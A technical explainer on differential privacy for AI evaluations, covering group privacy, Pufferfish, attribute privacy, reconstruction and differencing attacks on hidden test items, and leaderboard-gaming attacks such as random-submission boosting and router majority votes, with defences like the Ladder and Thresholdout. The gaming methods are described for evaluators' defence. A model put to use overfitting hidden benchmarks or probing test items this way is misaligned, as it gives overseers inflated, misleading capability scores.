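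Using the transcript as the unit here would be a mistake, because each item has ten transcripts that all contain the same prompt, which is usually what the evaluator wants to hide. One transcript can move the score by only 1/5,000, so the evaluator could add a tenth of the noise and still report ε = 1, but the guarantee for an item's ten transcripts together would be only ε = 10.

The calculation assumes she publishes one overall average. If she publishes a separate score for each of the ten runs, she makes ten releases, and their privacy losses add up.

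### Group privacy

The rule for linked records follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose datasets x and y differ in k records. We can turn x into y by changing one record at a time, which gives a chain of datasets x₀, x₁, and so on up to x_k, where x₀ = x and x_k = y. Each dataset in the chain is a neighbour of the next, so the ε inequality applies at every step:

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x_k) ∈ S]

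A procedure that guarantees ε-differential privacy for one record guarantees kε-differential privacy for a group of k records. This is called *group privacy*, and it also links the two common definitions of neighbouring datasets. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add-or-remove guarantee of ε implies a replacement guarantee of 2ε.

If δ is above zero, it grows much faster than ε. Each step in the chain adds another δ, and the steps before it multiply that δ, so the total is

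δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With ε = 1 and k = 30, the sum in brackets is about 6 trillion. Even a δ of one in a billion then gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing because probabilities never exceed 1.

Suppose a test has 500 items, 30 of which came from one expert. The evaluator publishes the model's accuracy with Laplace noise at ε = 1 per item. One item can change the score by 0.2 percentage points, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28 points.

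Together, the expert's 30 questions are protected only at ε = 30. Since e^30 is about 10 trillion, this bound rules out practically nothing. An observer who had the results on the other 470 items could subtract them from the published total and usually estimate, to within 3, how many of the expert's questions the model got right. Someone without those results would learn far less, but differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the observer already knows.

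To protect the expert at ε = 1, the evaluator has to allow for all 30 results changing at once. This raises the sensitivity to 30/500, or 6 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to √2 × 6, or about 8.5 points. A model with a true score of 70% could easily be reported at 62% or 78%.

| What the evaluator wants to protect | Number of items | Its ε if each item has ε = 1 | Noise needed to give it ε = 1 (standard deviation) |
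|---|---|---|---|
| One item | 1 | 1 | 0.28 points |
| A question in five wordings | 5 | 5 | 1.4 points |
| The expert's questions | 30 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| The whole test | 500 | 500 | 141 points |

The last row makes no sense for a score between 0% and 100%. Noise large enough to hide the results of the whole test would leave nothing worth publishing.

NIST describes a common way to reduce the noise needed to protect large contributors, which is to cap the number of records each may add. If the evaluator counts only 5 of the expert's questions and nobody else wrote more than 5, the sensitivity falls to 5/475 and the noise to about 1.5 points. The evaluator could also keep all 30 questions and give each one a sixth of the normal weight, which has the same sensitivity. With either method, the expert's subject counts for less in the final score.

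A cap helps when a few people contributed much more than everyone else, but not when 20 experts wrote 25 questions each. Capping each expert at 5 questions would leave 100, and one expert could still move the score by 5/100, or 5 percentage points. With equal contributions, the sensitivity is one divided by the number of contributors. It is therefore the same for a league of 20 clubs with 25 players each, where protecting a whole club at ε = 1 adds noise of about 7 percentage points to a figure such as the share of players injured.

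### Records that give each other away

Records can also be linked without a common author or owner. Suppose the expert's 30 questions all depend on one laboratory technique, so a model that knows the technique gets them all right and a model that doesn't gets them all wrong. The published total will be about 30 questions higher if the model knows the technique. At ε = 1 per item, the noise is usually under 3 questions, so an observer who can predict the score on the other 470 items can tell almost for certain whether the model got any particular one of the 30 right.

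The procedure has still met its guarantee, which compares the real dataset with one in which one result differs and the other 29 stay the same. The observer knows that such a dataset is very unlikely.

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, give a medical example. If someone passes an infectious disease to relatives, who pass it on to others, deleting that person's record does not remove the evidence of the illness, because the records of everyone who caught it still contain clues. A flu outbreak in a football squad would leave similar traces in several players' data.

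All the linked records can be treated as one group, but Bai and colleagues object that this often leaves too little useful information. In the infection example, any record might be linked to any other, so the group would be the entire dataset, as in the last row of the table. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, likewise find group privacy meaningful only for groups that are small compared with the dataset.

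### Facts about one record and facts about the whole

The finding that smoking causes cancer affects smokers even if they took no part in the study. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of a smoker named Mary, who pays more for insurance because of the finding but also joins a programme to quit. Differential privacy does not prevent either effect.

The reason is that the conclusion depends on many records. If a study followed 10,000 smokers and 1,500 of them developed cancer, Mary's record could change that count by 1. Noise large enough to hide a change of 1 makes almost no difference to a count of 1,500, so readers still learn how dangerous smoking is. If smoking were harmless, the data would be very different for hundreds of people, and the guarantee does not hide differences of that size.

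In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius defined privacy more strictly. He held that a release discloses something about a person if it lets others guess more accurately about them. NIST explains that later work showed a publisher generally cannot prevent this and still use statistics to learn about the world. Researchers therefore proposed the narrower goal that nobody should learn anything about a person from the database that they could not have learned without that person's data.

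### Four secrets

A guarantee that treats all of an athlete's data as one record covers that athlete's injury. If the league replaced all of one player's data with a healthy player's, the chance of any published result would change by a factor of at most e^ε. A guarantee that treats each measurement as a separate record would not cover an injury that lasted for weeks.

Even with the right unit, other people may work out that the player is hurt. Newspapers may report it, and teammates' data may contain clues, such as a substitute suddenly playing every match. The pooled data may also show that players often get hurt after a sharp increase in training. A rival who has watched this player train harder could then guess that he is at risk, as the insurer did with Mary.

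A team's training advantage is harder to protect. With a squad of 25 and ε = 1 per athlete, the guarantee for the whole team is only ε = 25, which is too weak to hide what the squad's averages reveal about its training.

Making the team the unit solves part of the problem, because the league-wide figures would then be nearly as likely if any one club had supplied completely different data. If only one club uses an effective training method, the noise has to hide most of that club's influence, so the league learns little about the method. But if many clubs use it, the guarantee doesn't keep it secret, since the league can discover that it works and clubs that had never tried it can copy it.

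The text of a hazardous prompt is a fact about one record, so an item-level guarantee covers it. Replacing the prompt with any other would change the probability of each published score by a factor of at most e^ε. But the prompt stays secret mainly because the evaluator doesn't publish it, and the noise adds only a little protection. The total depends on the wording only through the model's result on that item, so even an exact total reveals little about what the prompt said.

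The protection is weaker if the test contains reworded versions of the prompt, so the evaluator should treat all the versions as one record. The protection also does not hide what all the items have in common. Readers who see a published score for "questions about producing nerve agents" learn what the hidden prompts are about, however much noise the evaluator adds.

If a model has a dangerous ability, any useful score on a test of that ability will reveal it. Suppose a model completes 400 of 500 hazardous tasks. The published score will usually fall between 79.4% and 80.6% with ε = 1 per item, and between 74% and 86% with ε = 0.1. Either way, readers learn that the model can do most of the tasks. They would learn the same thing if any one task were removed, so differential privacy does not count any task as exposed.

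An evaluator could hide which model has the ability by changing both the unit and the statistic. Suppose an institute tests 40 models from different developers and publishes only how many exceed a danger threshold. If one record is a model, the count has sensitivity 1, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 changes it by about 1 on average. The public learns roughly how common the ability is but not which models have it. This would suit a report on the state of the industry but would not help someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to use.

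### Choosing the secret: Pufferfish

Researchers have tried to extend formal privacy to secrets that ordinary differential privacy leaves out. The most general attempt is *Pufferfish*, a framework that lets people who know the data define what to hide. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish* (2014), ask those people to specify three things:

- the possible secrets, such as "Bob has cancer" or "the company sold between 1 and 5 million units";
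- the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart;
- the beliefs that attackers might hold about how the data arose, written as probability distributions.

A procedure M then satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair of secrets s and t, every listed distribution θ under which both are possible, and every output ω,

Pr[M(X) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = ω | t, θ]

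Here X is the dataset, which the attacker regards as random. The probabilities cover both the attacker's uncertainty about the data and the noise, whereas in ordinary differential privacy they cover only the noise. The inequality limits how much the release can change the attacker's beliefs. If she thought s was three times as likely as t before the release, she will afterwards think it between 3e^(−ε) and 3e^ε times as likely.

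The choice of pairs allows fine distinctions. A hospital could let people learn that Bob is ill but not whether he has cancer or AIDS. A company could let rivals learn its rough total sales but not the figure to within 20,000 units. An AI evaluator could in principle list the pair "the model passes the danger threshold" and "the model does not".

Kifer and Machanavajjhala explain why some choices make the data useless. If a table with no cancer patients had to be indistinguishable from a table with 10,000, nobody could accurately estimate the number of patients. The evaluator's pair causes the same problem, because the test is meant to tell the two cases apart.

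The framework also depends on its assumptions about attackers. The two authors argue that such assumptions are unavoidable, because protecting data without them is hardly more useful than publishing nothing. But a definition that leaves out a plausible belief may fail against someone who holds it. An evaluator of a new AI model would have to list what outsiders might already believe about its abilities, including outsiders who may have used the model for weeks.

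Repeated releases cause further trouble. Bai and colleagues prove this with a procedure that has no privacy loss at all under Pufferfish when someone runs it once. Applied to an AI test, it would work as follows:

1. The secret is whether the model passed, and the attacker has a single known belief about what passing and failing results look like.
2. The evaluator takes the real results and invents a second set with the opposite outcome, drawn from that belief.
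3. She publishes both sets, always with the passing set on the left and the failing set on the right.

A reader sees one plausible pass and one plausible fail. She would have seen such a pair whatever the truth was, so her opinion does not change, and ε = 0. But if the evaluator runs the procedure again, the real results will reappear, while the invented ones will probably be different. The reader can then identify the real set and learn every result in it.

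This is an extreme case, and Bai and colleagues call such examples pathological, but it shows that the definition has no built-in protection against repeated use. They say this is why organisations rarely adopt it. They prove that Pufferfish losses add up in the normal way only if the procedure also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They solve this by taking an existing differentially private procedure and recalculating its ε to allow for how strongly the records influence each other. Stronger influence requires more noise.

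### Protecting employers as well as workers

Official employment statistics pose a problem much like that of the football clubs. A table of jobs by county and industry draws on records about workers and their employers. One large firm may account for most of the jobs in a cell, and a guarantee for each worker does little to hide that firm.

In *Utility Cost of Formal Privacy for Releasing National Employer-Employee Statistics*, Haney, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2017) studied this problem with US Census Bureau data. They found that the best differentially private methods of the time added too much noise for the tables to be useful. So they worked out what US privacy law was understood to require and used Pufferfish to write privacy definitions that met those requirements.

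Protecting a narrower secret allows more accurate results. Suppose one factory employs 5,000 of a county's 20,000 workers, and an agency publishes the county's total with Laplace noise at ε = 1. To hide whether the factory exists at all, the agency has to scale the noise to a change of 5,000 jobs, so the published total is off by 5,000 on average. If it only has to hide differences of up to 500 jobs in the factory's size, the average error falls to 500, but anyone can still learn roughly how large the factory is.

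In the Census Bureau tests, Haney and colleagues' methods had errors similar to or smaller than those of existing disclosure controls for many statistics when ε was 1 or more, though some complex statistics remained difficult. These results are encouraging for sports leagues because they come from real data about organisations that share an interest in secrecy. However, the law specified what the researchers had to hide, while football clubs would have to agree on this among themselves.

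An AI evaluator could use the same idea to protect the expert who wrote 30 questions. She could hide differences of up to 3 correct answers on those questions, rather than everything about the model's results on them. The noise would fall from 8.5 percentage points to about 0.85, but readers with enough other information could still tell whether the model did well or badly on the expert's subject.

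### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues designed *attribute privacy* for organisations that want to publish one statistic about their data while hiding another. It protects a summary of a whole column of a table, whereas ordinary differential privacy protects the rows, one person at a time. A hospital may want to hide the share of its own patients who have a disease, even if the rate in the population is public. A company may instead want to hide an underlying rate, such as the effectiveness of its new drug. Each case has its own definition, and both are versions of Pufferfish.

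For data that follow normal distributions, their method adds Gaussian noise with variance

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ²/ε² − V

or no noise at all if this is negative. Δ is the most that the expected value of the published statistic can differ between two versions of the secret. V is the natural variation that remains in the statistic once the secret is fixed. Subtracting V reduces the noise because the attacker does not know the individual records, so their natural variation already hides part of the secret.

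Suppose a club with 25 players wants to publish their average sleep but hide whether their average training load is slightly above or slightly below normal. These two situations differ by 0.4 of the standard deviation in load between players. Sleep has a standard deviation of 1 hour between players, and its correlation with load is 0.5 in size. Δ is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 hours, and V is (1 − 0.5²)/25 = 0.03. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.9 hours. This would make the published figure useless, because average sleep has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 hours across randomly chosen squads of 25.

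If the correlation were below about 0.05, the formula would require no noise, and the club could publish the exact average. Attribute privacy therefore requires little or no noise when the published statistic has little to do with the secret, but a great deal when the two are closely related. That close relationship is often why the statistic interests researchers.

The method also depends on the normal distribution describing the data well. Zhang and colleagues offer a version for other distributions, but its guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. A more general procedure avoids the approximation but may require an exponential number of calculations. Subtracting V creates a further risk for the club because it relies on outsiders not knowing how individual players sleep, and a player who moves to a rival takes some of that knowledge with him.

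Reports to advertisers on how their campaigns perform may reveal the make-up of an audience, such as the share with some sensitive characteristic. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies attribute privacy to advertising and finds that any minimally useful advertising system reveals something new about its audiences. It also finds that current systems give people very little control over which facts leak.

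### Whether the findings should be secret at all

Dwork answers complaints about Mary's premiums by saying that conclusions like the one about smoking are the whole point of a medical study. The same is true of the main result of an AI safety test. The public needs to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and a method that hid this would defeat the purpose of testing. A published score could also show a malicious person which model to use, but an evaluator worried about this has to restrict who sees the score, because noise affects every reader equally.

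The argument is weaker for facts about part of the data. Injury researchers need to know which training habits are dangerous across a league, but they often don't need to know which clubs have them. It is then reasonable to protect whole clubs, if enough of them take part to keep the noise tolerable. Similarly, the public may need a model's overall score on dangerous biology tasks but not separate scores for each technique, from which an attacker could learn where the model is most useful. The evaluator has to decide which breakdowns to publish before choosing ε, because accurate scores for each technique would reveal those strengths even if each prompt were well protected.

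## What published scores reveal about hidden test items

Noise is worth adding only if exact scores would reveal something about the hidden items. An outsider can learn almost nothing about any one item from a single total over hundreds of items, but can learn more by comparing two totals. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model got 412 of 500 items right, then withdraws one item because it contains a mistake and corrects the figure to 411 of 499. The model must have got the withdrawn item right, because otherwise the new figure would be 412 of 499.

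This is *differencing*, the same method that exposes a missing row from the two average incomes. Reporting percentages doesn't prevent it. With 500 items, 82.4% can only mean 412 correct answers, and with 499 items it can only mean 411. A wrong answer on the withdrawn item would have produced 82.6%.

If the evaluator adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each count, the difference between the two counts is off by 1.5 on average, which is enough to obscure a single answer. The withdrawn item still has a guarantee of ε = 1 because it affects only the first count. The other 499 items affect both counts, so their privacy losses add up.

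The result on one item matters most to an outsider who has seen that item, which the evaluator may have published to explain the correction.

### Reconstruction from many statistics

Evaluators often break a score down by topic, language or difficulty, and each extra figure reveals more about the hidden results. Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that someone with enough approximate counts can work out most of the individual records behind them. Their result led directly to the definition of differential privacy three years later.

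Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the attack for a database in which each record has a known part and a secret that is either 0 or 1. In an AI test, the known part could be an item's topic and language, and the secret could be whether the model got it right. Suppose there are n items and the attacker has a count of correct answers for every possible group of items. Each count may be wrong by up to αn. She then proceeds as follows:

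1. She lists every possible pattern of right and wrong answers.
2. She discards any pattern that disagrees with a published count by more than αn.
3. She picks any pattern that remains.

The true pattern always remains, and any other that remains differs from it on at most 4αn items. If a pattern differed on more than 4αn, then one kind of mismatch, such as right answers marked as wrong, would occur on more than 2αn items. For that group of items, the pattern's count would differ from the true count by more than 2αn. The published count is within αn of the true count, so it would be more than αn from the pattern's count, and the attacker would have discarded the pattern. With errors of up to 5% (α = 0.05), she correctly reconstructs at least 80% of the items.

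Nobody could publish or search through 2^500 counts, so this version works only in principle. The practical version uses a number of random groups proportional to n and linear programming, a standard optimisation method. It recovers most of the secrets if the errors in the counts are well below √n, which is about 22 items for a test of 500. Exact published counts meet this condition because they contain no errors. Cohen and colleagues also report that some of them used such attacks against Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise.

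An ordinary table of AI test results is much safer than this suggests. If each item belongs to exactly one topic, the counts don't overlap and the attacker cannot combine them, although the count for a topic with a single item still reveals that item's result. The attacker also has to know which items belong to which group. She may know everyone's age and address in a database of people, but outsiders usually know nothing about the individual items in a hidden test. The people who wrote or graded the items do know, and they could use detailed breakdowns to work out results that the evaluator never showed them.

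Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy either. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a publisher who calculates every statistic from a random half of the records. Nobody can reconstruct the other half, but the statistics may reveal everything about the half the publisher used.

### Recovering hidden answers from a leaderboard

Outsiders can learn more from a public leaderboard because they can choose what to submit. Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, typically publishes the test questions but withholds the answers. Participants submit their answers and see their scores on part of the test, and the remaining questions decide the final ranking.

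Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant can exploit the scores without solving any of the questions. If every question has two possible answers, the attack has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden answers. A random list gets 2,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The lists the attacker keeps get about 2,025 right on average, so each has a 50.6% chance of being right on any given question. A majority vote among hundreds of these lists combines their small advantages. A normal approximation gives the following scores for the resulting list.

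| Random submissions | Score with 500 hidden answers | Score with 4,000 hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 61% |

The final list would still score only 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned about the hidden answers, not the subject. Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden answers.

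They also simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score rose well above its true value, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000 counted. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which made no practical difference. With 4,000 answers, the proof holds for rounding errors of up to about 1.6 percentage points.

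### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the *Ladder*, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. This stops the attacker from learning which of her random lists scored slightly above 50%. Even with no margin, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, whereas she could use about 500 before.

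The margin also limits how often the published score can change. With a margin of 1 percentage point, it can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. This leaves relatively few possible histories of published scores, and Blum and Hardt use that to bound the error. For n hidden answers and k submissions, the best published score is off by at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

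With 4,000 answers, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by only about 13%. Under ordinary exact scoring, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase would multiply it by about 32, unless the score reaches its maximum first.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it from the data. A new submission has to beat the old one by about one standard error of the difference between them. They tested this version on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the small changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

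The Ladder assumes that participants don't share information across accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. An evaluator of AI models would face this problem if a developer submitted models through subsidiaries or partners.

The Ladder also provides no differential privacy, because it publishes each new record without noise. It is meant to keep the leaderboard accurate. *Climbing a shaky ladder* describes a later version that uses randomness to reduce the error bound from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

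### Why privacy keeps a reused test accurate

Differential privacy can also keep a leaderboard accurate, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. A reused test becomes misleading when developers choose models that happen to do well on its particular items. Differential privacy limits each item's influence on the published scores, so developers cannot use those scores to tune their models to individual items.

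A short calculation shows how this works on average. Suppose the evaluator draws her test items at random from a large pool, and all the scores a developer receives together satisfy ε-differential privacy. The developer uses the scores to choose a final model. Now imagine that the evaluator had used a different random item in place of item 7. By the post-processing property, the probability that the developer chooses any particular model changes by a factor of at most e^ε. In this imagined case the choice did not depend on item 7, so the chance that the chosen model answers item 7 correctly is simply its accuracy on the whole pool. In the real case, the chance is at most e^ε times as high. The same applies to every other item, so

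average accuracy on the test ≤ e^ε × average accuracy on the pool

If the true accuracy is 50% and ε = 0.1, the expected test score is at most 55.3%. With exact scores, the boosting attack could raise the test score to 79% on a test of 500 items while the true accuracy stayed at 50%.

Dwork and colleagues say that some experts already knew a version of this result for averages. They added a proof that large gaps are unlikely in any single case. A second paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives a bound on the chance of such a gap. With 2,000 items and a total ε of 0.05, the chance that the final model's test score is at least 5 points from its true accuracy is at most about 4%.

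A total ε of 0.05 doesn't go far if the evaluator spends some of it on every score. Laplace noise puts a single score on 2,000 items off by 1 point on average. If 100 scores share the budget equally, each is off by 100 points. The second paper therefore describes a procedure called *Thresholdout*, which spends the budget only when a developer's own estimate is wrong. It compares a model's accuracy on the developer's training data with its accuracy on the hidden test (the *holdout*):

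1. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the hidden test roughly agrees.
2. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden accuracy with Laplace noise and reduces a budget B by one.
3. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

The comparison in step 1 also uses noise, because even an answer of "close" reveals something about the hidden items. With n hidden items, a budget of B corrections and noise of scale σ in the returned scores, the whole exchange satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2B/(σn). For example, 10,000 items, a budget of 10 and σ = 0.01 give ε = 0.2. This holds however many times the developer asks, because only corrections reduce the budget.

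Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data with 10,000 variables, none related to the answers. An analyst selected up to 500 variables that seemed useful on both a training set and a hidden set of 10,000 records each, then built a classifier from them. With exact scores, the classifier's accuracy on the hidden set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 variables were weakly related to the answers, and the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the idea can work in practice but don't test the formal guarantee.

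An AI evaluator usually doesn't have the developer's training data, but she could use the model's score on a public part of the benchmark as the initial estimate, since the proof allows any source for it. This would fit ISED's proposal to hold back part of every benchmark as a check on the published part. If a model had trained on the public questions, its public score would be much higher than its hidden score, and Thresholdout would then release the hidden score with noise added.

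### Scores on many tasks

The Ladder assumes a single ranking, but language-model benchmarks usually report scores on several tasks. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best at coding, or the best for someone who cares equally about coding and translation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) tested whether these extra rankings let a developer exploit a hidden test.

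The researchers used past results from four benchmarks: HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite, which cover a range of language tasks; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which evaluates models with downloadable weights. They divided each benchmark into three parts. The attacker used the first to choose two models with different strengths. The researchers used the second for the reported leaderboard scores and kept the third to check the final result.

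The attacker then submitted thousands of randomly generated *routers*, which are rules that send each prompt to one of the two models. When only one model succeeds on a prompt, a router gets the answer right if it happens to choose that model. As in Blum and Hardt's attack, the attacker used the leaderboard to find routers that had made lucky choices and combined them by majority vote into a final router.

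Each attack ran under two kinds of leaderboard. One published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. The other published the router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all the tasks and better on at least one. A *false winner* was a final router that came first on the leaderboard's items but not on the items held back for checking. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials for each benchmark, each with a different split between leaderboard items and checking items.

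| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Items on the leaderboard | Submissions | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

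The final router never came first on the held-back items. On HELM Capabilities with task scores, its average rank was 1.3 on the leaderboard's items but 5.7 on the held-back ones. The best published overall score was also misleading. In the worst tenth of trials, it differed from the best held-back score by at least 8.4 points with task scores, averaged over the four benchmarks, and by at least 4.1 points with overall records.

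Task scores helped because they revealed far more routers than overall records did. On HELM Lite, the leaderboard published the task scores of about 13,000 random routers in an average trial, but a random router almost never set an overall record. Publishing only overall records was still unsafe. On the other three benchmarks, about two routers per trial set a record, and following these lucky routers was often enough to produce a false winner.

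Allouah and Duchi also tried requiring each new result to improve on earlier ones by a margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced false winners to 66.8% with task scores and 8.4% with overall records. Larger margins reduced them further but also hid some real improvements.

The attacker did not need to see the hidden prompts, because a router can apply a random rule to the text of any prompt it receives. This makes the attack more relevant to hidden AI tests than reconstruction from published tables, which requires knowledge of the individual items. The attack does require an evaluator who will score thousands of submissions.

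### How large the test has to be

Allouah and Duchi also worked out how many items a leaderboard needs to stay accurate against any possible strategy. They use ε for the largest error they will accept in a published score, so their ε measures accuracy and not privacy. For a fixed ε and k submissions, the required number of items grows as follows:

- in proportion to log k, if the number of criteria (such as tasks) is fixed;
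- in proportion to √k, if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k.

Raising the number of submissions, k, from 1,000 to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Because log k grows so slowly, a few extra criteria are enough to reach √k growth.

With more criteria, more submissions can be the best at something. Suppose one model scores 90% on coding and 10% on biology, a second scores 60% on both, and a third scores 10% on coding and 90% on biology. The first is best if only coding counts, the second is best by 10 points if both subjects count equally, and the third is best if only biology counts. All three results are therefore useful to somebody, and each gives developers more information about the hidden items.

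With one ranking and a margin of 10 points, at most 11 submissions in a row can each become the new best. If users can weight the criteria however they like, the number that can do so grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Publishing only the winner's name for each weighting doesn't avoid the √k growth, because a developer can submit models in pairs and learn something about the scores by seeing which model wins.

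Their solution, the *Frontier Ladder*, combines the Ladder with differential privacy. It keeps a list of the best results so far and handles each submission as follows:

1. It finds the weighting under which the submission improves most on the list.
2. It adds noise when comparing this improvement with a threshold.
3. If the improvement is too small, it publishes nothing new.
4. If the improvement is large enough, it adds Gaussian noise to the score on each criterion, publishes the noisy scores and adds them to the list.

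As with Thresholdout, the privacy loss depends mainly on how many submissions pass the comparison. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test size therefore grows with log k.

The proof uses very cautious settings. To keep published scores within 5 points of the truth, it sets η, the privacy parameter for the whole exchange, to about 0.0004. At that setting, the noise on a 2,000-item test would be larger than the whole scale from 0% to 100%. Allouah and Duchi tested the margin without this noise in their benchmark experiments, and they ask whether a simpler method could work with realistic tests.

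### What an attacker learns about the items

These attacks reveal information about results and answers, but none of them recovers the wording of a prompt. Differencing shows whether a model got one item right. The boosting attack on a contest produces guesses at the answer key that are slightly better than random. The router attack shows which of two models tends to do better on the hidden prompts.

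Scores may also reveal whether a known question is in the test. Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 old exam questions and suspects that the evaluator took some of her 500 items from it. The developer could submit a model that answers the questions in one half of the pool and refuses all others. The number of correct answers shows roughly how many of the hidden items come from that half. By repeating this with smaller groups, the developer could identify individual test questions, but only ones that the developer already has. This is a form of membership inference, and Cohen and colleagues point out that reconstruction attacks can serve the same purpose.

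A developer could also rig a model to answer correctly only when a prompt contains a certain word, then use the score to count the prompts with that word. Piecing together a whole prompt this way would take a great many submissions. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the prompts as they arrive, and adding noise to the score would not prevent this.

### Experience with reused tests

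Developers have reused some test sets for years without much harm. ImageNet's 2012 image-recognition contest had a test set of 50,000 images. By 2019, researchers had published hundreds of results on it and had probably tested thousands more versions of their models on it, according to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. When other researchers collected new images in the same way, accuracy changed, but the models that had scored higher mostly still did.

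The evidence from Kaggle is more mixed. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing reused and fresh test sets there frequently revealed significant overfitting, but a 2019 analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle contests found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use.

Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that developers who respond only when a new model is clearly better than the previous best act as though the leaderboard were using the Ladder. Feldman and colleagues added that exploiting a test is harder when each question has many possible answers. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 categories is almost always wrong, so its score gives little information about the right answer. Their best attack on ImageNet started with a good existing model, considered only its most likely answers for each image, and used 5,000 submissions to raise its score by about 3 points.

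Neither explanation is fully reassuring for language models. A benchmark with many tasks gives developers many ways to be the best, which weakens the protection that Blum and Hardt described. Open-ended questions have countless possible answers, but a router only has to choose between the answers of two existing models. Allouah and Duchi say they found a weakness but did not show that ordinary developers exploit it, deliberately or by accident. To find out whether they do, someone would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and then test those models on fresh items.

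### How many submissions an evaluator receives

The risk depends heavily on how often developers can get a score. In the Kaggle photo contest, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each. Allouah and Duchi's attacker made up to 32,768, but they do not report how many submissions real evaluators receive.

A government institute that tests each major model once or twice before its release would give any one developer only a handful of scores. With ten submissions, the boosting attack gains about 3 points on a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. Chance alone moves the score on such a test by about 2 points, so the attack would achieve very little. A developer could learn little about the hidden items from exact overall scores unless the institute changes the test between releases or publishes scores for very small categories.

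An automated service that scores every version of a model during training could receive thousands of submissions from one developer. In that case, limiting the number of scores would be simpler than adding noise and would not make the scores less accurate. The evaluator could also use separate items for the final result, as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends for contests, and withhold scores on those items while developers are still improving their models. An evaluator who cannot write enough new items but wants to give frequent feedback on many tasks has a much stronger reason to use differential privacy.

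## How much noise a single release needs

Privacy noise barely reduces the accuracy of an overall score on a long test, because the score already contains a larger error from the choice of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a very large pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share s of n items right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model that gets half of 500 items right, this sampling error is about 2.2 percentage points, while Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.28 points.

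The two errors are independent, so their variances add up. Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, give the variance of the noisy score as

p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²)

where p is the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The first term comes from sampling and the second from the noise. With 500 items, the total error is 2.25 points instead of 2.24, a difference that no reader would notice.

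The second term has n² in its denominator, so noise matters much more on short tests. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for a model that gets half the items right.

| Items | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 1 | Both at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.9 | 47.1 | 55.3 | 471 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 71 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 14 |
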